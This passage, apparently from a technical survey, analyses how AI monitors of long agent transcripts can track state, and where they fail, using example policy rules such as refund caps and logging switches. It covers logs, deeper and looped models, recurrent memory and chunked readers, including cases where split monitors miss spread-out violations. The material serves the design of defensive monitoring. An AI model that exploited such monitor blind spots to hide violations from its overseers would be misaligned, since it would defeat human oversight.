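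Other assumptions lead to a different list of hard problems. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) limits the information that can cross any dividing point in the text to a fixed number of bits summarizing the earlier part and a fixed number of earlier tokens that the later part can look up. Parity is easy in this model because one bit summarizes everything before the dividing point. Deciding whether a sequence has more 1s than 0s takes a number of tokens proportional to its length, because the running difference can outgrow any fixed number of bits. A transformer that averages can answer that question with a simple comparison of two counts. Under each theory, some simple checks need a log that grows with the transcript, but which checks these are depends on the theory's assumptions.

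### A reasoning budget

At 10 tokens per event, a log of 4,000 events takes 40,000 tokens. Writing it adds fairly little attention computation. Reading the 600,000-token transcript takes about 180 billion comparisons between positions for each head, and writing the log adds about 25 billion. The delay matters more, because the model has to write one token at a time. At 100 tokens a second, the log takes almost seven minutes.

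A monitor that has to approve each action before it happens could spread this time over the session by adding one line per call. If it instead starts a new log at every call, the total is

$$
10 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 4000) = 80{,}020{,}000
$$

tokens, which would take more than nine days at the same speed. Many monitoring systems send each request to the model afresh, so the operator has to make sure that the earlier log, or at least its last line, is part of the request.

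The monitor can save tokens by recording only events that change the state. If the session has 12 switch commands, 12 lines (about 120 tokens) are enough, as long as the monitor finds every switch command and checks each write against the right line. This is consistent with the lower bound for parity, which covers the worst case, where almost any event could be a switch.

A fixed token limit will eventually be too small for a rule whose log must grow with the transcript. A limit of 2,000 tokens has room for 200 lines, and the model has to guess or find a shortcut for any events beyond that. Tomlinson and colleagues tested such limits on GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. The tasks included deciding whether a path connects two points in a network and finding three numbers with a given sum. With internal reasoning off and instructions to write exactly 50 or 100 words, the model got worse as the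 inputs grew. With 200 words, it was almost perfect up to the largest size, about 100 items. When the model was free to choose the length, its reasoning grew roughly in proportion to the input, but it often stopped growing for tasks that need no log, such as finding the largest number.

A monitor should also write its log before its verdict. If the required format puts the verdict first and the model has no hidden reasoning, the verdict comes from a single pass, and all the limits on a single pass apply, however long the explanation is. The model could in principle correct itself afterwards, but this seems to be rare. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on carrying out written arithmetic procedures, and compared how often the first answer was right with how often any answer in the output was right. The average difference was less than a tenth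 of a percentage point.

### Formats that hold up on longer logs

A transformer that can represent a correct log may still not learn to write one longer than those in its training data. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* extends the C-RASP theory to written reasoning. If the model uses a fixed set of symbols and C-RASP can express each step of its reasoning, the whole computation is still in TC0. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, the length-generalization guarantee cannot cover rule E, even though a transformer that writes a log of linear length can represent it.

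The task is hard because the model has to find a particular place in a long text, such as the next event to process, and retrieve the latest value of something that has changed many times. Retrieving the latest value is the flip-flop problem, which already put rule C outside C-RASP. The memory in Li and colleagues' construction depends on this kind of lookup.

The paper proposes a remedy for each. For finding places, every item gets its own label, called a signpost, which the log repeats. Tool calls with unique numbers would serve this purpose. For changing values, the log records both the old and the new value, and only when they differ. The model can then work out the current value by counting. If $\text{in}(v)$ is the number of recorded changes to $v$, including the starting value, and $\text{out}(v)$ is the number of changes away from it, then $v$ is the current value exactly when

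$$
\text{in}(v) - \text{out}(v) = 1.
$$

With both remedies and a supply of labels that grows with the input, the guarantee covers everything a Turing machine can compute. As before, it assumes an idealized learner and does not specify the length at which it takes effect.

The same trick can help a monitor that doesn't write out its reasoning. Suppose the approval system in rule C records only changes, as "not granted to granted" or the reverse. An email is then legitimate exactly when the grants so far outnumber the withdrawals by one, which C-RASP can check. The operator could therefore move rule C into the class with a guarantee just by changing the log format. In a related test in the paper, three open-weight models had to give the final values of variables in code without any reasoning. All three did much better when comments in the code gave the old and new values at each change.

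The evidence on written reasoning comes from short inputs. The researchers trained transformers with 25 million parameters on sequences of up to 30 items and tested them on sequences of up to 60. On parity, an ordinary log failed beyond the training lengths, while one based on value changes worked up to twice those lengths. On rearrangements of five items, signposts alone worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding value changes improved the results. These figures come from the best three training runs.

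In *The Imitation Game*, Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, on reasoning that imitates a Turing machine. Computer programs generated the training texts for 18 tasks. Each text lists every step in order, keeps each step as small as possible, and copies the values a step needs before computing with them, so the model doesn't have to search a long text and calculate at the same time. The trained model handled inputs 5 to 10 times longer than those in its training data. When adding large numbers, it was right 97.0 percent of the time at the training lengths and 86.5 percent on the longest inputs. Two earlier formats scored 24.0 and 35.0 percent on the longest inputs.

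In Hua and colleagues' results, which of the three features matter seems to depend on the task, although they report that leaving out any of them sharply reduces accuracy on long inputs. On a task that calls for a greedy algorithm, accuracy on the longest inputs fell from 62 to 30.8 percent when the model didn't copy values first. On a dynamic programming task, the version that didn't copy them scored 74.8 percent and the full version 71.8.

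For rule D, these findings suggest a line such as "call 2,731: switch, logging was on, now off", which includes a signpost, the value the step needs and the change. At about 15 tokens per line, a full log would take 60,000 tokens instead of 40,000.

### How errors build up

Even a model that has learned the right format makes occasional mistakes. If each line of a log is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, all $n$ lines are right with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. At one error per 1,000 lines, fewer than 2 percent of 4,000-line logs would have no errors. To get 90 percent of such logs right, the model would have to make no more than about one error per 38,000 lines.

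Short tests cannot establish an error rate that low. The three models that solved all five of Lee's documents each tracked 5,000 swaps without a visible mistake. Under the same assumption, this is consistent at the 95 percent level with an error rate as high as one in 1,700. At that rate, a model would get a session of 4,000 swaps right only about 9 percent of the time. The true rate may be far lower, but showing that would take many more long documents.

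In Panda and colleagues' test, models received a procedure with steps such as "add the last two results" and had to give the final number. Average accuracy fell from 63 percent with 5 steps to 20 percent with 95. If every step had carried the same risk of error for every model, accuracy would have fallen to almost zero at 95 steps, so the average must combine models or problems with very different error rates. Accuracy also fell by 24 points when steps used results from up to seven steps back instead of only the most recent ones. This is a bad sign for per-customer totals, where the last relevant line may be thousands of lines back.

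Some of these errors were arithmetic, as the procedures included multiplication and division, and the answers had to be right to three decimal places. The models were also weaker than today's best, though they included Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters and lost more than 55 points between the shortest and longest procedures. The models also often failed by answering too early, giving no answer, or writing out fewer steps than the procedure had, so many failures were not wrong calculations.

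*Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) sorts such errors by type. In one of its tasks, which closely resembles rule D, a coin starts heads up and the model must track it through up to 50 steps in which people may or may not flip it. The model can misremember the last state, misread an action, update the state wrongly, skip or add steps, or track the coin correctly but copy the wrong final state into its answer. Accuracy dropped sharply as the number of steps grew, mostly because a few of these error types became much more common.

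The errors are not independent either, since a model reads its own mistakes as input. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) looks for conditions under which the total error stays bounded in long chains. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models became more likely to make a mistake after seeing mistakes in their own earlier turns. Making the models larger did not help, but switching on reasoning did. With reasoning on, earlier mistakes did not lower the accuracy of Qwen3 models at turn 100, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

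How much reasoning helps a current model keep exact state seems to depend on the task and on how the model reasons. Writing out the steps let one model solve nearly all of Lee's two-event sequences. When asked whether a sequence has more 1s than 0s, GPT-5.2 was close to chance without reasoning and almost perfect with internal reasoning. But when Tomlinson and colleagues turned off internal reasoning and asked the model to count in its visible answer, it often refused or gave a wrong total without working through the count. Reasoning did not help most models count identical letters, but it usually helped monitors find a single dangerous action. It seems most useful when each step has something distinct to refer to and the model works through every step.

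Carrying the state forward may also reduce errors. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tested models on a series of changes to a situation and found that accuracy fell as the changes accumulated. Replacing the early changes with the correct resulting state improved accuracy, even though that state was more complicated than the original one, so the models evidently had more trouble with the number of steps than with the complexity of the state. A monitor that starts from the last line it wrote gets the same benefit only if that line is correct. This matters more for rule D than for rule C, because under rule C the next approval notice corrects a mistake.

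## Monitors with more layers or a recurrent memory

A monitor that writes a line for each of 4,000 events needs several minutes, because it produces the log one token at a time. It could avoid the delay by tracking the state internally. For rules D and E, this requires either more layers as transcripts get longer or a memory that the model carries from one token to the next.

### More layers for longer transcripts

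As in NC1 circuits, combining neighboring events in pairs covers 4,000 events in 12 rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that transformers can carry out these rounds for every finite automaton. For an input of $n$ tokens, their construction takes

$$
4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5
$$

layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. With $n = 4{,}000$ this is 53 layers. But the formula counts every token, including those that leave the state unchanged, so the 600,000-token session takes 20 rounds and 85 layers. A session twice as long would need only four more.

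By the same formula, a model with 32 layers can follow any finite automaton for 64 tokens, and one with 80 layers can do so for 262,144. The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 tokens because it allows a fractional number of rounds. Other constructions might reach further with the same number of layers.

To see whether training finds such weights, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on sequences of up to 1,024 rearrangements from the group $A_5$, the hard core of rule E. For each depth, they found the greatest length $n$ at which the best model was still at least 95 percent accurate. The number of layers $d$ closely followed

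$$
d = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8.
$$

On this line, 24 layers are enough for about 310 rearrangements. If the line continued, 4,000 rearrangements would take about 42 layers, which is within the range of current large models. Making the model wider helped far less. With six layers, each doubling of the vectors' length added only about seven rearrangements, so reaching 4,000 this way would take vectors whose length is a 169-digit number.

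These models had an advantage over most monitors because their training data included the correct arrangement after every step. A monitor that learns only from final verdicts gets much less information. The models were also trained and tested on the same range of lengths, so the experiment does not show that a deep transformer would stay correct on longer sessions.

### Blank tokens and repeated layers

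An operator can give a model more computation without changing its weights by adding blank tokens after the transcript, which is called padding. The blanks work like the rows of dots that some models write, except that the model can process them all in parallel. Suppose a rule forbids moving money in a circle through three accounts. The model could use one blank for each set of three transfers, check there whether the transfers form a circle, and then use attention to detect whether any check found one.

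*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proved that averaging-hard-attention transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve exactly the problems in TC0 if the number of blanks may grow as any fixed power of the input length. Earlier work had shown only that they could solve nothing outside TC0. Padding therefore adds parallel work but no sequential steps, and a padded monitor of this kind still cannot check rule E if TC0 and NC1 differ. The number of blanks can also be very large. Checking 4,000 transfers for circles would take 64 billion.

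A model can add sequential steps by running a block of its layers repeatedly, which is called looping. The number of repetitions grows with the transcript, while the number of weights stays the same. The looped version of the log-depth construction repeats a block of eight layers once per round and then runs nine more layers. For the 600,000-token session, this comes to 169 layers run in sequence, or about two passes through an 80-layer model. Writing a log of 40,000 tokens would instead take 40,000 passes in sequence.

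With padding and about $\log n$ repetitions, a transformer can also solve the network problem behind the rule on confidential invoice rows. In each repetition, it finds the pairs of files connected by chains of copies up to twice as long as before. For 1,000 files, ten repetitions and 38 layers are enough, but the construction uses a billion blanks, one for each choice of three files. A written log with one line per copy would take far fewer tokens.

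Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) argue in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* that looping only postpones the problem. All positions go through each repetition together, so each new state still appears at a later layer than the last, unless the model can combine events. It can do this for a finite automaton, because the joint effect of two events fits in a small table. Their objection is stronger for states with no such compact description, where the model may need a separate repetition for each event.

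Even a model with enough layers to work out a fact can do so too late for its early layers to use the fact when they process the next words. In experiments, Gemma 2 9B settled on the meaning of an ambiguous word, such as "bank" in a story about fishing, only in its later layers. Its early layers could not use that meaning when they processed the following words, and the model sometimes answered as if the word had its other meaning. A monitor could similarly recognize in its later layers that an approval applied only to a test system, and then misread the next command.

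### A memory that the model updates at each token

A recurrent layer passes its result for one token on to the next token in the same layer, like the clerk who keeps a running note. In older designs such as the LSTM, the update depends on the memory's contents in a complicated way, so a computer has to go through training texts one token at a time. Linear recurrent networks use a simpler update,

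$$
H_t = A_t H_{t-1} + B_t,
$$

where $H_t$ is the memory and the matrices $A_t$ and $B_t$ depend on the current token but not on the memory. A computer can therefore multiply the matrices for many tokens together in advance, which makes training on long texts much faster.

Gated DeltaNet (GDN), the recurrent design tested on StateBench, has the update

$$
S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top})\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^{\top}.
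$$

The memory $S_t$ is a table, the key $k_t$ works like an address in it, and $v_t$ is the value to store there. The number $\beta_t$ controls how strongly the update replaces the old value, and $\alpha_t$ can scale down the whole table. To follow rule C, the layer uses the same key for every approval notice. With $\alpha_t = \beta_t = 1$, each notice erases the old status and writes the new one. For all other tokens, $\alpha_t$ stays at 1 and $\beta_t = 0$, so the status does not change. A single layer with fixed precision can therefore follow rule C on transcripts of any length, although a softmax transformer with fixed precision cannot.

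### Why negative eigenvalues matter

In Rule D, the matrix $I - \beta k k^{\top}$ multiplies the part of the memory along $k$ by $1 - \beta$ and leaves the rest unchanged. Its eigenvalues are 1 and $1 - \beta$. In the original design, $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, so neither eigenvalue is negative.

Suppose the memory is a single number and each switch command multiplies it by the same factor. With a factor of 0.9, the memory shrinks toward zero, and with limited precision it eventually stops changing. After that, it is the same whether the number of commands is odd or even. With a factor of −1, the memory alternates between 1 and −1 forever, as rule D requires.

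Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, proved that linear recurrent networks without negative or complex eigenvalues cannot compute parity at every length. They proposed letting $\beta$ go up to 2, which extends the range of eigenvalues from $[0,1]$ to $[-1,1]$ at no extra computational cost. This also makes swaps possible. With $\beta = 2$ and $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, the matrix is

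$$
I - 2kk^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},
$$

which exchanges two entries. For rule E, the memory can hold five numbers, with a 1 for the verified account and a 0 for each of the others. Each swap command then exchanges the right two numbers, and one layer follows the label through any number of swaps.

Some rules require more than negative eigenvalues. Mamba, another linear recurrent network, uses diagonal matrices, which multiply each entry of the memory separately and so cannot exchange two entries. Grazzi and colleagues showed that a network with real diagonal matrices cannot count modulo 3, even with negative eigenvalues.

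Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. They trained models on parity with up to 40 symbols, tested them on 40 to 256 symbols, and scaled the scores so that 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect. Using the extended range raised Mamba's score from 0.00 to 1.00 and that of DeltaNet, a version of GDN without $\alpha$, from 0.02 to 1.00. A transformer scored 0.02. On sequences of swaps among five items, a DeltaNet with only one layer learned the task fully.

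When each token could stand for any rearrangement of the five items, every model failed before the sequence reached 30 tokens. Spelling out each rearrangement over four tokens helped a five-layer DeltaNet stay accurate up to about 200 tokens, or 50 rearrangements. Such a monitor would therefore do better with a log that lists every swap separately than with one that records several swaps as a single command.

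### When rounding makes the difference

On StateBench, even GDN models without negative eigenvalues handled soluble problems, which seems to contradict the impossibility result for parity. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* offers the explanation that Grazzi and colleagues assumed the model multiplies numbers exactly, whereas a real model rounds the results.

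The paper gives an example in which a GDN layer rounds every product to two decimal places. With $\beta = 1$ and $k = (-0.8, 0.6)$, the matrix has eigenvalues 0 and 1:

$$
A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}.
$$

In exact arithmetic, applying $A$ twice has the same effect as applying it once, so the memory could not keep alternating. With rounding, $A$ turns $(0.12, 0.15)$ into $(0.11, 0.16)$, and applying $A$ again turns it back. The layer can therefore distinguish odd from even numbers of commands in a transcript of any length.

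The earlier theorem therefore does not cover every real model. The trained models may not have used rounding in this way, and a monitor that did might fail on hardware that rounds differently. The paper leaves open how many soluble rules GDN can follow without negative eigenvalues. Allowing negative eigenvalues is the safer choice for an operator who needs rules D and E.

### How much data tracking takes to learn

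A transformer may need far more examples than a recurrent network to learn the same tracking task, even if both could represent it. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, February 2026) measured the difference in more than 200,000 training runs. The models had to add numbers modulo $m$, which requires tracking $m$ states. With $m = 2$, this is the same as tracking the logging setting. For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest training set from which at least one of 15 runs learned the task. They tested the models on new sequences of the same lengths as those in training.

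The table gives results for sequences of up to 20 numbers. In the "running" columns, the model learned to give the current total after each number. In the "afterwards" columns, it learned to read the whole sequence and then write out all the totals, as in a chain of thought.

| States | Transformer, running | Transformer, afterwards | LSTM, running | LSTM, afterwards |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 2,000 | 744 | 2 | 13,400 |
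| 3 | 66,800 | 1,200 | 6 | 40,300 |
| 5 | 2,000,000 | 1,700 | 80 | 68,100 |

The transformer also needed more examples for longer sequences. With two states and running totals, it needed 27 for sequences of up to 5 numbers, 313 for up to 10, and 11,700 for up to 30, while the LSTM never needed more than 4.

When the training data gave only the final answer, as a monitor's verdict would, the transformer learned parity for sequences of up to 10 symbols. It failed to learn it for up to 20, even when trained on nearly all of the roughly two million possible sequences. The LSTM learned it for up to 30 symbols from 54 examples. But recurrent networks also had trouble as the number of states grew, and with 20 states the LSTM failed at every length.

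To find out why transformers needed so much data, Ebrahimi and colleagues compared one model trained on all lengths from 2 to $L$ with separate models for each length. If $N_n$ is the number of examples needed for length $n$ alone and $N_{\text{joint}}$ the number for all lengths together, the sharing factor is

$$
\kappa = \frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L} N_n}{N_{\text{joint}}}.
$$

A $\kappa$ above 1 means that what the model learns at one length helps at others. For transformers with written reasoning on addition modulo 5, $\kappa$ was 0.28, so a single model needed over three times as many examples as all the separate models combined. Recurrent networks had values far above 1 with running totals, and these were also the cases in which they stayed correct at twice the training length. Apparently, the transformers had learned a separate method for each length, and the recurrent networks had learned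 a single update that they could repeat.

The models were small and the sequences far shorter than any agent transcript, so the numbers can't be used to predict how many sessions a developer would need. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that the growing need for data might help explain why language models get worse on long inputs. That explanation could apply to rules D and E, but it fits Martin and Roger's results on dangerous actions in long coding sessions less well, because there was no state to track.

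### What a fixed-size memory loses

The LSTM's poor results in the last column of the table show the main drawback of recurrence. To write out the totals afterwards, the model must remember the whole sequence, not just the latest total, and a recurrent network can't look back at every number as a transformer can. The advantage of its fixed-size memory is that the computation needed to read a transcript grows in proportion to the transcript's length, rather than with the square of the length as in attention.

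In GDN, a table whose keys have 128 entries can keep at most 128 keys completely separate. With more than 128, the keys interfere with one another, as customers' vectors do when a transformer counts refunds. Other heads and layers add capacity, but the model still has to select what to store before it processes the input that determines what it will need. This is a serious problem for an auditor whose policy arrives after the run. Rereading the stored transcript with the policy placed first would help, because the model could then store what is relevant to the policy.

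Grazzi and colleagues report scores for 1.3-billion-parameter models on three tests of finding information in a text. On SWDE, which uses web pages, a transformer scored 66.6 and three recurrent models scored 41.4 to 50.6. On FDA, which uses regulatory documents, the transformer scored 27.4 and the recurrent models scored 6.2 to 19.9. On SQuAD, which asks questions about short passages, the transformer scored lowest, at 31.5, and the recurrent models scored 35.2 to 42.6. These recurrent models did not allow negative eigenvalues. In a separate comparison of 340-million-parameter DeltaNets, allowing negative eigenvalues raised the scores on SWDE and SQuAD but lowered the score on FDA, so the change does not reliably improve recall.

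### Combining recurrence with attention

Hybrid models alternate recurrent layers with attention layers. Suppose rule E's label has moved to account 4, and the monitor must compare a payment with that account's number, which appeared only once, near the start. The recurrent layers can track the label, and an attention head can find the number. Attention helps the monitor look up such details, but it does not extend the list of finite-state rules the monitor can represent, because GDN with negative eigenvalues can already represent all of them.

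Hybrids followed StateBench's swaps only after being trained directly on them, so a developer would probably have to train a hybrid monitor on simulated sessions labeled with the correct state after each call. Mozer and colleagues consider combining GDN-style layers with attention promising, partly because these layers can still be trained in parallel.

The experiments described here used artificial sequences and general language tests, not agent transcripts, so they do not show whether a hybrid can recognize a swap command among 150 tokens of tool output or how often it would raise false alarms. A useful test would take a hybrid and a transformer with the same size and training data, run both on complete agent sessions, and score rules that need recall separately from rules that need state tracking.

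## Splitting the transcript into chunks

Most monitors find an event more easily in a short transcript than in a long one. An operator can take advantage of this without changing the model by cutting a long transcript into chunks, giving each chunk to a separate reader, and combining the readers' reports. For the 600,000-token session, 12 readers could work in parallel, each taking 50,000 tokens, or about 333 calls. Together they would make about 15 billion comparisons between positions for each attention head, a twelfth as many as a single reader.

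### When every reader answers "clean"

In the simplest design, each reader returns "clean" or "violation", and the monitor raises an alarm if any reader returns "violation". This works for rule A, because a deletion falls within one chunk, but it fails for rule B. If every chunk contains five refunds, the session has 60, which is over the cap of 50, but each reader processes only five and returns "clean".

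Giving the readers a lower limit would prevent missed breaches but cause false alarms. If 12 chunks contain 51 refunds, at least one chunk contains five or more, so readers that flag five refunds would never miss a breach. But they would also flag a session whose only five refunds fell in the same chunk. Any scheme with only two possible answers per reader will fail. For example, the rest of the session may contain 45 refunds, so a reader must answer differently for five and for six. The same argument applies to any two counts from 0 to 51, so each reader's report needs 52 possible values, as does the note of a monitor that reads from start to end. The simplest report is the number of refunds in the chunk, which the monitor adds to the other readers' counts.

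To check the limit of $10,000 per customer, each reader has to return a list of customers with their totals, and a shortened list can leave out a customer who is over the limit. Suppose there are twelve chunks, and in each one customer 7 receives $1,000 and a different customer receives $2,000. Customer 7 receives $12,000 in all, but if each reader returns only its largest total, none of them reports customer 7. Shortening does work for some tasks. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding the second-smallest number in a long text, where each reader returns only the two smallest numbers in its chunk.

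### A table for each chunk

Under rules C, D and E, a reader can't judge its chunk alone because it isn't given the state in which the chunk begins. It can instead compute the outcome for every possible starting state and return the results as a table.

Take rule D, and suppose the session has three chunks with these relevant calls:

- Chunk 1: switch, switch, write
- Chunk 2: switch
- Chunk 3: write, switch

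Readers that assume logging is on when their chunk begins would find nothing wrong in any of the three. Their tables show otherwise:

| Setting at the start | Chunk 1 ends | Chunk 2 ends | Chunk 3 ends | Chunks 1 and 2 end | All three end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | off | off | off | breached |
| off | breached | on | breached | breached | breached |

Logging is on at the start of the session, still on after chunk 1, and off after chunk 2, so the write in chunk 3 is a breach. To combine two neighboring tables, one looks up each result of the first in the second. This gives a table of the same form, and any neighbors can be combined first as long as the chunks stay in order. For example, combining chunks 2 and 3 first gives the same last column. Each round combines neighbors in pairs, as in the NC1 circuits for finite automata, so 12 tables take four rounds.

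The tables are small. The one below counts the different reports that a reader might need to return for each rule.

| Rule | Possible reports | Whole bits |
|---|---:|---:|
| A: no deletion | 2 | 1 |
| B: at most 50 refunds | 52 | 6 |
| B: at most $10,000 each, any number of customers | no limit | no limit |
| C: email only while "granted" | 6 | 3 |
| D: no writes while logging is off | 7 | 3 |
| E: pay only the verified account | 146 | 8 |

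For rule E, a chunk without payments can rearrange the accounts in 120 ways, each with its own table. A payment is legitimate for only one starting position of the label, so a chunk with payments has at most one row that is not "breached" in its table. This adds 25 possible tables, plus one in which every row is "breached". Distinguishing all 146 tables takes eight bits per chunk, five more than a monitor needs for rule E if it reads the session from the start.

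Readers could also work in order, each passing the current state to the next. Each would then need only one row of the table, but would have to wait for the reader before it. Working in parallel saves time when the readers write logs. At 10 tokens per call and 100 tokens a second, a log of 333 calls takes about 33 seconds to write, while a log of the whole session takes almost seven minutes. Recording two starting settings in each line adds a little to the 33 seconds.

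### How much the readers have to communicate

*Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra et al., 2025) analyzes how the resources such systems need depend on the task. In its model, $w$ transformers split an input of $N$ tokens equally. At each step, a transformer can add a token to its own reasoning or send one to another transformer or to all the others, and the recipients add it to their own text. One transformer, the manager, gives the final answer. The table shows how the need for three resources grows, leaving out constant factors.

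| Task | Total steps | Longest chain of dependent steps | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up one fact | $w$ | constant | constant |
| State tracking | $N$ | $N/w + \log w$ | $w$ |
| A chain of $k$ lookups | at most $wk$ | $k$ | $k$ |

The middle column of costs is a rough measure of elapsed time.

To look up a fact, such as a supplier's account number, each reader searches its own chunk and only the one that finds the fact replies. The number of messages is constant only if the other readers stay silent. In the paper's detailed proof, they each send "not found", which takes $w$ messages. Readers in a real monitor should probably do the same, because otherwise a crashed reader looks just like one that found nothing.

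For state tracking, each reader condenses its chunk in about $N/w$ steps, and neighbors then combine their results in about $\log w$ rounds. With 4,000 events, this takes roughly 337 steps for 12 readers and 47 for 100. If the updates are reversible, as in rules D and E, adding readers also requires more messages, because one more switch command in any chunk would reverse the final setting and so every reader has to send something.

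Splitting a transcript among several readers doesn't reduce the total work. A single model can simulate all the readers by writing out their steps in turn, labeled with each reader's number, so the total is the same up to a constant factor. Since a single transformer with hard attention can't compute parity with little writing, a few such readers can't either.

A monitor that traces where report.csv came from follows a chain of lookups. The manager asks all the readers what the file was copied from, one answers, and the manager then asks the same about the source file. With $k$ copies this takes $k$ rounds, and adding readers doesn't make it faster. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that the number of messages must grow with $k$ in the worst case, where two readers hold alternate links of the chain.

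Transcripts avoid that worst case because they are chronological. Every file's source appears before the file itself, so the reader of the last chunk can trace the file back to the start of that chunk and pass the name it reaches to the reader of the previous chunk. With 12 chunks, 11 such handovers are enough even for a chain of 100 copies. If a file combines material from several others, the reader has to pass on several names.

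### Why voting is no substitute

Another way to use many models is to give each of them the whole transcript and take the most common answer. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that this is hopeless for parity if each model writes only a short text. Suppose $w$ hard-attention transformers, which may all be different, each write at most a multiple of $\log N$ tokens. To be right on every sequence of $N$ events, the group needs

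$$
w = 2^{\Omega(N^c)}
$$

members for some constant $c > 0$, so $w$ grows almost exponentially. With pairwise combination, $N$ members are enough. The proof turns the vote into a circuit:

1. For any given reasoning text, a circuit of constant depth with AND and OR gates can check whether a particular model would write exactly that text.
2. There are at most about $N^{C \log N}$ texts of the permitted length, for some constant $C$. One copy of the circuit for each text, with an OR gate on top, gives the model's answer.
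3. A majority gate over the $w$ models' circuits gives the result of the vote. The whole circuit has about $w \cdot N^{C \log N}$ gates.
4. Aspnes, Beigel, Furst and Rudich proved in 1991 that a circuit of this kind, with depth $d$ below a single majority gate, needs at least $2^{\Omega(N^{1/(4d)})}$ gates to compute parity.

Taking logarithms gives

$$
\log w \;\ge\; \Omega\big(N^{1/(4d)}\big) - C(\log N)^2,
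$$

and the first term eventually outgrows the second. "Eventually" can be a very long time. With $d = 10$ and all the constants set to 1, the bound has no force until the sequence is longer than about $10^{230}$ events. It also applies only to groups that never make a mistake, although the researchers expect something similar to hold for groups that are usually right.

In practice, the models may be too inaccurate or too similar for voting to help. If each model is right 60 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a vote among 101 of them is right about 98 percent of the time. But voting can't improve on pure guessing, and models that have lost track of a long series of switches are close to guessing. Copies of the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes.

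### Experiments with Llama

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested these designs on Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, with 100 runs for each setting. For the parity task, the models received strings of 16 to 512 bits. In one design, eight models each read the whole string and voted. In another, each reader took eight bits and sent its answer to a single manager. In the third, models combined results in groups of four, level by level. The layered design was the most accurate at every length, and its lead grew as the strings got longer. The single-manager design lost less accuracy on long strings than voting did.

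Llama 3.1 8B had to find one planted sentence in texts of 10,000 to 100,000 words. The test covered 121 combinations of text length and sentence position, with ten trials each. Voting found the sentence in almost every combination, but in five it failed all ten times. When readers worked on chunks of at most 2,000 words, accuracy never fell below 70 percent. On chains of 4 to 20 lookups among up to 500 facts, the question-and-answer method generally beat voting, and its lead was larger on longer chains. Voting was sometimes better on the shortest chains, probably because each round of questions and answers adds another chance of error.

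These experiments did not test state tables for rules like E. In the test with swaps among five items, the instructions had each worker start from the positions the previous worker had left and had the manager copy the last worker's result, so the computation was sequential rather than parallel. For parity, each table reduces to a single bit, because a chunk either reverses the setting or leaves it alone.

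The researchers also warn that a design with many workers and one manager only moves the problem of long inputs to the manager. The manager can easily handle twelve short tables, but if an operator cuts the session into 600 chunks and each worker returns a 500-token summary, the manager has to read 300,000 tokens, half the length of the original transcript. They recommend combining reports in layers and adjusting the number of reports per layer to what the models can handle.

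In all these tests, the researchers decided in advance which model sent what to whom. *Silo-Bench*, a benchmark of 30 tasks in which each model holds part of the data, suggests that letting the models decide this is unwise. The models in its tests chose suitable patterns of communication and exchanged plenty of information, but systematically failed to combine it.

### How large the chunks should be

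A system that combines reports in layers can also make mistakes at every layer. As with misread switch commands, an odd number of parity errors makes the final answer wrong. If each model call combines $k$ inputs, $N$ bits take $(N-1)/(k-1)$ calls. Combining 512 bits in groups of four takes about 170 calls. If each call independently has a one in 1,000 chance of error, the final answer is wrong 14 percent of the time. Larger groups need fewer calls, but each call is harder to get right.

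If a model misreads one event in 1,000 regardless of input length, splitting a long transcript doesn't help with rule D, because the chunk readers misread as many events in total as a single reader would. Splitting helps only if models make fewer mistakes per event on shorter inputs, and the improvement outweighs any errors in combining the results.

Xu and colleagues describe this trade-off by splitting a system's score, as a share of the ideal score, into three factors:

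$$
\rho_{\text{system}} = \rho_{\text{task}} \times \rho_{\text{aggregator}} \times \rho_{\text{model}}.
$$

The task factor is the best score possible from perfect reports in the required format. The aggregator factor measures how much the actual manager loses when it receives perfect reports, and the model factor measures how much the readers' mistakes lower the score. If readers return only "clean" or "violation" for rule B, the task factor is low, and improving the readers or the manager cannot raise it.

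They also prove that chunking must do better than a single reader beyond some length if the single reader's loss, $-\log \rho$, grows faster than linearly with input length while the loss per chunk stays bounded. Such growth can't continue indefinitely for a monitor that answers yes or no, because guessing is right half the time on a balanced test, which caps the loss at $\log 2$. But it may occur over a range of realistic lengths. In their tests of 2024 models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, accuracy in retrieving a value dropped quickly beyond some tens of thousands of tokens, and weaker models reading chunks often beat GPT-4o reading the whole text.

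To choose a chunk size, Xu and colleagues try each candidate on a few random documents and keep the size with the best average score. An operator who uses this method should include violations spread over several chunks in the sample. If every violation in the sample is local, the test will favor chunks that are too small for rules whose violations are spread out.

### Deception in chunks of 20 messages

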